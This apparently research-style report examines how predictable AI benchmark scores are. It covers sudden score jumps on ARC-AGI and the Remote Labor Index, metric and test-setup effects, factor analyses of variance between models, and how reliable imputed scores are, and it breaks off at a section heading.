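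Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had a general index of 174, which was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Epoch AI fitted that trend to data from before Astra. It gives about 168 for the release date, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the result is at the upper edge of the interval. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index after fitting the trend. The change moved strong models by only about a point on average, but that is enough to make it unclear whether Claude Fable 5.2 falls within the interval.

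Fable 5.2 could be stronger than expected on everything, so one high value on the general index doesn't show that it is a new kind of model. A few seed scores would show general strength, but they show an unusual profile only if they include the benchmarks on which the model is unusual.

Whether new kinds of model will keep disrupting predictions depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so any improvement to it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. In that case, the correlations in the table would hold only until a developer changed its priorities.

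Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world and sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries. But benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, so we can't use accurate predictions for past models to tell which one we are in. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results still follow general capability. However, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

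## Why can scores on a single task jump without warning?

Scores on a single task can jump because many benchmarks give credit only when every part of an answer is right. A model can improve for months while its score stays near zero, until another ordinary improvement raises the score by tens of points. An average over many tasks rarely jumps like this because the scores on those tasks jump at different times. But imputation estimates single scores, and if no source model has made the jump, the data contain no example of it for a method to learn from.

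Some famous jumps look smaller once the models in between are included. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months, mostly in moderate steps. But on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, one release nearly doubled the best score.

### Averages hide the jumps

Suppose an index averages 100 tasks, and models go from 0% to 90% on each task in a single step. If the steps come at different levels of ability, each one adds only 0.9 points, and the index rises almost in a straight line. The index is then easy to predict, even though it is hard to predict which task will jump next.

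Owen found something similar in back-tests for Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He took 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and estimated how strong each should be from its size and amount of training data. He then fitted S-curves to the weaker models' scores and used them to predict the stronger models' scores. When the predictions covered up to a tenfold increase in training computation, the average error was 6 points on aggregate scores from MMLU and BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers.

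On individual BIG-bench tasks, more than half of the errors were below 10%, but some were much larger, especially on multiple-choice tasks. The method also needed scores that had already risen somewhat above the floor, because scores near the floor barely determine the curve.

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied a problem closer to imputation. They collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models and 313 tasks. A small neural network predicted each result from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The network explained more than 95% of the variation in randomly hidden results, and it did almost as well on tasks known for sudden jumps as on the rest.

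One of the most predictable tasks was a form of arithmetic on which scores rise abruptly. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data already included similar results that showed the jump, such as those for other models or for the same model with a different number of examples. That explanation fits the rest of their evidence. It also means the result is weak evidence that the network could predict a jump in a newly released model, because the first model to make a jump has no similar results in the table that already show it.

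The network also tended to overestimate scores, and in several cases it predicted a jump that did not occur. Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and Ye and colleagues mostly tested interpolation.

### Does the scoring rule create the jump?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the definition, a model performs no better than chance until it reaches a certain scale, and then does much better. Multi-step reasoning is one example.

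Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of metric often produces the jump. An exact-match metric, for example, gives a model no credit for an answer that is nearly right. When they replaced such metrics with continuous ones, most of the sudden rises became smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

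*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the mechanism in one line. If $Z_s$ is the hidden quality of an answer from a model of scale *s*, and $\tau$ is the quality needed to pass, the score is

$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the average answer is 2 units below the pass mark, the model scores 2%. Raising the average by 2 units brings the score to 50%, and another 2 units bring it to 98%. Quality rose by the same amount both times, and nothing special happened inside the model when its average answer reached the pass mark.

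This doesn't account for every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) re-scored partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. On all the metrics, performance improved markedly only after the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticizes the test used to show that most BIG-bench metrics produce no emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not meet the test's threshold for an emergent ability, even though the last step is 70 points.

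There is also evidence that luck in training can decide whether a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models trained from different random seeds to add numbers. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error.

This clustering makes scores hard to impute. If a new model has an even chance of scoring 5% or 85%, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 45%, which will be wrong by 40 points either way.

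The dispute is about what happens inside a model as it grows. It matters less for someone filling in a score table, because the table contains the scores benchmarks report, and most of those use the harsh metric. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case, the estimates would still have to reproduce the jumps.

### A task with 20 steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model completes it only if it gets every step right. If mistakes on different steps are independent, a model with a success rate of *p* per step completes the task with probability $p^{20}$. Raising *p* from 80% to 95% raises the score from about 1% to 36%.

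Now suppose a separate benchmark measures single-step success, and two source models score 80% and 85% on it. We want to predict a stronger model's 20-step score from its score on that benchmark. The table compares the true 20-step score with two predictions, each from a straight line through the two source models. One line uses percentage points and the other uses logits, as BenchPress does.

| Success per step | True 20-step score | Line in points | Line in logits |
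|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (source) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 85% (source) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% | 7% | 17% |
| 95% | 36% | 9% | 75% |
| 99% | 82% | 12% | 99.9% |

The line in points misses the jump. The line in logits predicts a jump that is far too large, and at 95% its error is 39 points, compared with 27 for the line in points. Better measurement would not help, because the source scores here contain no noise. The true relationship is a curve on both scales, and two scores near the floor are not enough to determine its shape.

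Anyone who knew that the task had 20 independent steps could calculate the score by raising the success rate per step, 0.95, to the 20th power. But a score table doesn't record how many steps a task takes, and real tasks are less regular. Some steps are harder than others, and a model that checks its work can notice and repair a mistake. The multi-step explanation therefore accounts for a jump after it has happened, and may help a developer who can measure success on each step, but it doesn't help much when only the final scores are available.

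### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

A multiple-choice question has only one step, so this account doesn't cover it, yet Owen found such tasks among the hardest to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the wrong answers. They tested five families of openly released models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks, and followed each question through the stages of scoring:

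1. Find the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability of the options.

At the first stage, the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. At the second stage, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

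Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option will change, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that errors in these predictions don't cancel out over many questions.

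This complicates the earlier argument about metrics. The Brier score is continuous and compares the probabilities of all the options with the correct answer, but it was hardly more predictable than the second stage. Making a metric smooth doesn't make it predictable if it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest modelling each wrong option separately for each question, though they leave open whether such trends can be extrapolated. This would also require probabilities that a table of total scores doesn't include.

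### ARC-AGI-2 rose in many moderate steps

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 seem to jump dramatically if one compares only the earliest and the latest. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. The table adds some of the models in between. The score for early December 2025 comes from ARC Prize's review of its 2025 contest, those from June 2026 onwards from ARC Prize's results table, and the three in between from two secondary collections, AI Stats and IntuitionLabs.

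| Date | Model | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | −3.5 |
| Early December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | −0.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | 0.1 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 0.8 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | 1.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 2.1 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 2.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 2.9 |
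| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 3.1 |

The first step in this table is 35 points, but it covers roughly seven months, so it is not evidence of a sudden jump. From December 2025, no step is larger than about 16 points. On the logit scale, scores rose fairly steadily, by about 0.4 a month up to December 2025 and 0.3 a month after it.

One developer's score can jump even when progress at the frontier is steady. Anthropic's score rose by 32 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were released about two months apart. An estimate for Opus 4.6 based only on Opus 4.5 would have been far off, but GPT-5.2 had already scored about halfway between the two.

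### ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*. The next record was 1.5%, according to an ARC Prize post copied on Hacker News in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

Larger increases followed, all on the standard test setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 2 September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

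The steps to 30.2% and 62.7% were abrupt when measured in percentage points. The first may have been smaller than it looks, because The Decoder mentions a result of around 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models, though it still gives 7.8% as the previous record. OpenAI's models have no intermediate score, and their result rose by 55 points in under eight weeks.

The four steps from 0.5% to 62.7% were similar in size when measured in logits, between 1.1 and 1.7 each, so the S-curve that imputation methods use describes the shape of the rise quite well. But the curve doesn't predict the speed of the rise, which was about one logit a month, roughly three times as fast as on ARC-AGI-2. Someone who started from 0.5% in March and assumed the pace of ARC-AGI-2 would have predicted between 3% and 4% for September.

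ARC-AGI-2 scores were also a poor guide to how the models would rank on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 led Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, 92.5% to 90.4%, but scored only about a quarter as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. The test setup may explain some of that reversal. OpenAI argued that the official setup discarded its model's reasoning after every move, and The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked the necessary features.

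ARC Prize offers a likely reason for the speed. Frontier models showed what it calls "a more binary-like pattern," in which a model that had worked out the rules of a game generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people at first. If understanding a game is nearly all-or-nothing, a modest improvement in working out rules can turn many low scores into high ones at once.

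### The Remote Labor Index doubled in one release

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the best agent at launch scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects.

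The next records were 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, then 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists these scores for the latest models:

| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Neither Anthropic's table nor Scale Labs' leaderboard has a score between 21.3% and 41.3%, so this jump doesn't depend on leaving models out. The 20-point gap is also too large to be luck, because with 240 projects the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4 points.

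Other benchmarks would have given some warning, but only to someone who already had Fable 5.2's scores on them. Anthropic's table has percentage scores for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on ten other benchmarks, and the median gain was about 0.7 logits. The same gain would have raised Fable 5.1's 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index to 31%. That crude estimate is a large rise, but it is still 10 points below Fable 5.2's actual score. The gains ranged from 0.2 logits on an office-work test to 1.6 on a robotics simulation, which would have put the Remote Labor Index score anywhere from 21% to 51%.

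The index also shows how a strict metric can hide progress. Besides counting acceptable projects, reviewers compare pairs of AI results and rate each model by how often its work is better. Scale Labs found that these ratings rose steadily from one generation to the next while almost no projects passed. An observer could have seen from the ratings that the work was improving, but not how soon clients would begin to accept it.

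### Changed test setups

A score can also jump because the test changed while the model stayed the same. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two official setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measured the effect of similar changes on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. For GPT-6 Astra, the setup matters even more at lower reasoning effort. At low effort, it scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one.

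The change in setup doesn't explain the improvement between the two models, however. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, compared with 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's score on public games, while ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra's on hidden games. But under the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the hidden games than on the public ones, so the comparison probably doesn't exaggerate the gap.

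Changing a model's setup can drastically change its score on a single game. A Hacker News comment quoting ARC Prize's technical report says that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a custom setup. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the setup.

A score table that mixes setups will contain jumps unrelated to ability. ARC Prize's summary table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. The score for GPT-6 is close to the 99.9% from the adapted setup, while the score for GPT-5.6 is the official 7.8%. An imputation method fitted to this column would learn a much steeper rise than either setup shows alone.

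The same problem affects the earlier increases on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with better software tools and added a second agent to criticise the work. It also raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better setup.

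Changing the judge can also make scores jump. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, whose results human reviewers had accepted 3.3% of the time. The automated judge accepted 17.9% of results from GPT-5.5 and 18.8% from Opus 4.8, while human reviewers accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. If the Center had replaced its reviewers with the automated judge, recorded scores would have jumped, mostly because of measurement error.

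### Targeted training and leaked answers

Developers can also train a model for a particular kind of test. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI after training on the benchmark's public training set. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase". Although the hidden test puzzles were new to the model, such a score is weaker evidence of its other abilities than the same score from a model without that training, and an imputation method can't distinguish the two.

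Contamination, where the model has already seen the test questions or their answers, can also raise one score sharply without improving the ability that the benchmark measures. To reduce this risk, ARC Prize reports top scores only on hidden puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and Scale Labs keeps 230 of its 240 freelance projects private.

The ARC-AGI-2 contest gives further evidence that leaked answers are not the main cause of the rise in scores on that benchmark. Contestants' systems have to run offline on a fully private set of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.0% in 2025 to 91.3% in 2026, a rise comparable to that of the commercial models. Private puzzles prevent a system from memorising the answers, but it may still have been trained heavily on similar puzzles.

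## What share of the variation between frontier models cannot be predicted?

No source measures this share directly. For frontier models released at about the same time, a reasonable estimate is that between a third and three fifths of the variance in scores cannot be predicted from a model's other scores. Published figures for the unexplained share are usually much lower, sometimes under 5%. Most of them cover models of very different strength, and many show how well a few factors fit known scores, which is easier than predicting missing ones.

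### Shared ability, specific skill and noise

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. The share of it that a method explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (s - \hat{s})^2}{\sum (s - \bar{s})^2}$$

where $s$ is a model's score, $\hat{s}$ the predicted score and $\bar{s}$ the average. The unpredictable share is $1 - R^2$. Squaring makes the explained share look generous. If a method explains 80% of the variance, its typical error is still 45% as large as the error from guessing the average for every model.

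Models' scores on a benchmark differ for three reasons: factors that also affect other benchmarks, such as general ability; skill specific to the benchmark, which a developer can build by training a model heavily on similar tasks; and measurement noise. Imputation can predict only the differences due to the shared factors. Running the benchmark would also capture the specific skill, though the measured score would still contain noise.

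Most studies separate the variance due to the factors from the rest, but can't split the rest into specific skill and noise. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning or effort setting) on 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The results imply that the main factor accounts for 65% of the total variance and two further factors for 22%. The remaining 13% is specific skill and noise together.

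Zhu gives two higher figures for the main factor. The factor accounts for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, which is less than their total variance. The first principal component explains 79.4% of the total variance, but it includes some specific skill and noise along with shared ability. Published percentages are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same definition.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) separates noise from skill. It scored 14 models on 950 metrics, and the first component explained 80% of the variance, compared with 9% when the scores were shuffled. The differences that component left unexplained had a typical size of 0.082, and the measurement error was 0.027. Because variance depends on the square of these values, noise made up only about a ninth of the unexplained variance. The rest reflected real differences between models,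 but it was spread over many small components, so adding a second factor would have recovered little of it.

### Why the highest figures are weaker than they look

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain 91% to 98% of the variance in their score table. They calculated this on four blocks of the table in which every model had a score on every benchmark.

| Benchmarks | Models | One component explains | Two components explain | Minimum possible for two |
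|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

The last column follows from the size of each block. After subtracting each benchmark's average, the scores of six models can vary in at most five independent directions. The two largest of these five components must explain at least 40% of the variance, and would explain about two thirds if the scores were random numbers. The baseline for the actual 95.9% is therefore two thirds rather than zero, and 95.9% is far enough above it to show that the pattern is real. The block with 42 models has the opposite weakness, since it contains only four benchmarks.

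These calculations held out no scores and derived the components from the same scores they explain, so the percentages measure fit rather than predictive accuracy. The blocks also consist of widely reported benchmarks, which may track general ability more closely than a new or specialised test would.

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks have a similar problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that for half the benchmarks in their table, the best-matching other benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.97. The correlation between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search, is 0.99, but it is based on five models. The researchers warn that all five are frontier models, that the strongest tends to do best on both tests, and that the correlation is little evidence of any relationship between the two skills.

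Choosing the best match from many candidates inflates such correlations further. If a benchmark shares five models with each of 100 unrelated benchmarks, its strongest correlation with any of them will be above 0.95 or below −0.95 about three times in four.

Studies with more models give lower figures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite the same study for 85%, which seems to come from an earlier analysis of 1,232 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Burnham attributed about half of the variance in Epoch AI's data to the main component.

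Researchers don't agree on the number of factors either. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Zhu notes that another team counted eight across 60 models, and that the number depends on the counting rule as much as on the data.

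Ye and colleagues' figure of more than 95% for BIG-bench is better evidence because it comes from hidden results, but their models ranged from very small to very large.

### A wide range of models inflates the explained share

The same prediction error can leave almost none or almost all of the variation between models unexplained, depending on how much their scores differ. Suppose the part of a score that the factors miss has a standard deviation of 5 points. The unexplained share is then 25 divided by the variance of the scores.

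| Standard deviation of the models' scores | Share the factors explain |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 94% |
| 10 points | 75% |
| 7 points | 49% |
| 5 points | 0% |

On many benchmarks, a score table covering models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5 resembles the first row. A comparison of this month's leading models is closer to the last two rows. The prediction is equally accurate in every row, but in the last one the factors explain none of the differences between the models. The illustration assumes the residual stays at 5 points. Near a benchmark's ceiling, both the residual and the differences between models would probably shrink.

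*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) shows the effect in real data. On five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models. Later models tend to be better at everything, and this alone makes benchmarks correlate. Removing the time trend from each benchmark lowered the explained share to 77%, so the unexplained share rose from 10% to 23%.

Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven released over the next six months, and 64% for four released after reasoning models arrived. With all the periods pooled, it explained 93%. The last period can't support a conclusion by itself, because the first component would explain around 60% even if four models had random scores on four benchmarks. The drop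 after removing the time trend is better evidence, since it uses all 19 models.

Zhu's attempt to remove the trend was less conclusive. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 points, so there may have been no real drop.

The general ability of the strongest models is also harder to measure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* measured general ability in two ways that ranked the 14 models almost identically, but the four strongest were within 0.13 of each other on one measure and spread over 0.42 on the other. A method that relied on the first measure would predict nearly the same scores for all four.

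### Predicting benchmarks that the method has not seen

Zhu's second test comes closest to measuring how well imputation works for frontier models. Zhu used the same 96 configurations to try to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of economically useful work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), τ³-Banking (banking workflows) and τ²-Bench (customer service with software tools).

1. Remove the benchmark and split the models into five groups.
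2. Set one group aside, and calculate the factors from the other four groups' scores on the remaining 11 benchmarks.
3. Use those four groups to learn how the factors relate to the removed benchmark.
4. Predict the removed benchmark for the group set aside, then repeat with each of the other groups.

A plain average of the other 11 scores explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors explained 80.8%, leaving 19% to 23% unpredicted. Using several factors instead of one average helped only with linear methods and hurt with methods based on decision trees, so the advantage of several factors is less certain than the overall share of variance explained.

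BenchPress's random-hiding test gives a similar share. Its median error was 46% of the error from guessing each benchmark's average, and squaring that ratio gives roughly 21% of the variation left unpredicted. This is only a rough equivalent, because a median doesn't reflect the size of the largest errors.

Both numbers include the easily predicted differences between older and newer models. In Zhu's data, release timing and scale alone explained 45.9% of the variance in the four work benchmarks, leaving 54.1%. The factors left 19.2% of the total variance unexplained, which is 35% of that remainder. For the plain average, the same calculation gives 42%. So for models of the same age, roughly 35% to 42% of the variance remains unpredicted. This calculation assumes that the factors already capture the information in the release date. Zhu's results support this assumption, since adding the date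 and other model details did not improve on the factors alone.

These conditions are favourable for a new release. The method used 11 known scores for every target, all from tests that Artificial Analysis had run with the same setup. The other three work benchmarks were among those 11, so a model's result on Terminal-Bench could help predict its GDPval score. Zhu did not withhold all four at once, and chose the models to set aside at random, not by release date.

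### Predicting science scores from coding scores

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, studied a harder case, in which only one other score is known. The data cover 34 models from 10 developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. Amin fitted a straight line that predicts a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from its score on SWE-bench Verified:

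$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench} + 46.4$$

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench, for which the line gives a science score of 87.9%. Its actual science score was 91.3%. Across all 34 models, the correlation was 0.72, so coding scores explained 52% of the variance in science scores. The typical residual was 8.2 points. In a core set of 23 models that excludes duplicates and some older models, the correlation was 0.65, and coding scores explained only 42% of the variance.

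Amin then held out one developer at a time, fitted the line to the others and predicted the missing developer's GPQA scores. Only four developers had enough models for this.

| Developer held out | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.5 |
| Google | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | 10.6 |
| Anthropic | 12.4 |

The mean of the four is 9.2 points. Amin's figures imply that GPQA scores in this panel have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so guessing the panel's average for every model would also miss by about 9. A single coding score therefore barely helped with predictions for an unfamiliar developer. This is consistent with the finding that removing a target's own company reduced BenchPress's accuracy only slightly, because BenchPress still had many of the target's other scores.

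Coding scores were even less useful among the strongest models. The top five on SWE-bench were within 1.3 points of each other, which corresponds to a 0.7-point gap on GPQA according to the line, but their actual GPQA scores spanned 9.1 points.

Thirteen of the newer models Amin lists, from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 74% and 81% on SWE-bench. Within this group, SWE-bench scores explain only 3% of the variance in GPQA scores. That result depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose listed GPQA score of 74.1% is far below the rest. Without that model, the explained share is 23%, still less than half the share for the full panel.

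The GPQA scores listed for DeepSeek-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 also look wrong. They appear to be the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a different test. Correcting them would probably raise the correlation for the full panel and would change the error for DeepSeek. Neither model is among the 13 newer ones.

Predictability also depends on which benchmark score is known. For nine models with scores on three tests, GPQA explained 78% of the variance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, while SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, explained 42%. The first principal component of the three tests explained 82%. Used as a measure of predictability, that last figure would greatly overstate how well a SWE-bench score predicts a score on Humanity's Last Exam.

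### Finding the best models on a benchmark

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether BenchPress's estimates could identify the best models on each benchmark. They hid part of each model's scores, filled the gaps with the estimates, and compared the resulting top group with the true one.

| Group | Share of the true group recovered |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 72.4% |
| Top 20% | 79.3% |
| Top 30% | 83.9% |

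Scores that were not hidden kept their true values, so real measurements placed some of the models in each top group. Even so, on a typical benchmark, more than a quarter of the places in the top tenth went to the wrong model.

A narrower range of ability would produce the decline towards the top, but part of the decline comes from the small size of the group. The top tenth of a benchmark's models is only two or three models on average, so one wrong choice gets a third or half of the group wrong. A longer list also has more models safely above the cut-off. The table therefore shows that imputation is unreliable for picking the leaders, but not how much of the variance between them is unpredictable.

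### How much of the unexplained part is noise

Even a perfect prediction method could not match a noisy score exactly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that scores differ by 1 to 3 points between repeated runs of the same model, and that a different test setup can shift a score by more than 5 points.

The difference between two runs includes the luck in both, so a single run has less noise, with a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 2 points. By the same reasoning, a 5-point gap between setups adds about 3.5 points of noise to a table that mixes them. The table below uses 1.5 points for luck alone and 3.8 for luck and setups combined.

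| Standard deviation of the models' scores | Noise share, same setup | Noise share, mixed setups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1% | 4% |
| 7 points | 5% | 30% |
| 5 points | 9% | 58% |

When all the scores come from a single setup, noise is a minor part of the problem unless the models' scores are very close. In a table compiled from developers' announcements and outside leaderboards, noise could account for more than half of the differences between leading models on some benchmarks. Small benchmarks are noisier than these averages suggest. CritPt, a physics test, has 70 problems, so a 3-point difference between runs is about two problems.

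The effect of a setup isn't random, and it can be far larger than 5 points, as the two official setups for ARC-AGI-3 show. Reasoning effort has a similar effect. Amin compared GPT-5.4 at standard and very high effort and found that its position relative to the line moved by 7.8 points, nearly as much as the typical residual across all 34 models. Some of the variation that looks like unpredictable skill therefore comes from the tester's choice of settings.

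### A reasoned range for frontier models

To measure this share directly, a study would need to select frontier models released within a few months of each other, predict their scores from older models and a few seed scores, and rerun the benchmarks to estimate the noise. None of these studies does all of this.

The low end of the range, about a third, comes from adjusting Zhu's results for release date. Predictions for a new release would probably be worse, since BenchPress's errors with five seed scores were larger in the release test than in the random-hiding test.

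The high end comes from testing MatrixFormer on held-out models from the BenchPress table, where its root-mean-square error was 77% as large as that of a method hardly better than guessing column averages. Squaring that ratio gives the share of variance left unexplained, 59%. Those models were not all at the frontier, so the figure is a rough guide to the high end, not a limit. The unexplained share can be much higher when the only seed score comes from a different field, as in Amin's study.

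The error in points that this range implies depends on how much frontier models' scores vary on the benchmark. If 40% of the variance is unpredictable and the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical error is about 9 points. If the standard deviation is 3 points, a typical error is about 2. On a nearly saturated benchmark, almost all of the remaining variance may be unpredictable even though every estimate is within a few points of the actual score.

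## Can a method tell in advance which imputed scores will be wrong?

A method can only partly predict which imputed scores will be wrong. BenchPress uses a reliability score to rank its estimates from safe to risky, and the ranking works well on randomly hidden scores. The safest-ranked fifth of estimates have a median error of 1.83 points, compared with 4.63 for all estimates. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained and tested the reliability score only on randomly hidden scores, never on later releases. Like the estimates, it depends on the source models, so it can miss errors that occur because a new model is unlike them.

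### Predictors can agree and all be wrong

Disagreement between methods is a warning sign. If several methods fill the same cell with very different numbers, most of them must be wrong. But agreement doesn't show they are right, because they may all have learned the same pattern from the same source models.

The earlier example with source models P, Q and R shows both cases. They scored 5%, 27% and 73% on benchmark C. Target model T lies between Q and R on benchmarks A and B, while a second target scored higher than R on both. Three methods give these estimates for C:

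| Method | Estimate for T | Estimate for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | 50% | 95% |
| Straight line through the raw scores on A and C | 55% | 77% |
| Average of the two most similar source models | 50% | 50% |

The estimates for the stronger model range from 50% to 95%, a clear warning that an imputed score may be wrong. The methods disagree because they extend the pattern beyond R differently, while an average of source models can't go beyond R at all.

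The three estimates of T's score on C are within 5 points of each other. Suppose T's developer trained it heavily on the skills that A and B test but neglected those that C tests, so its true score on C is 20%. All three estimates are then at least 30 points too high, because no source model had such a profile. Comparing the estimates doesn't reveal the error, and adding ten more methods fitted to P, Q and R would only make the agreement look more convincing.

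BenchPress measures disagreement among 15 predictors, including itself. Twelve fit two factors to the score table and differ only in the transform, the penalty or the fitting procedure. The other three average the scores of similar models. Comparing different transforms is a sensible way to detect extrapolation, but these predictors could easily agree on a wrong estimate for a model whose scores depend on a new third factor.

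### Thin support in the table

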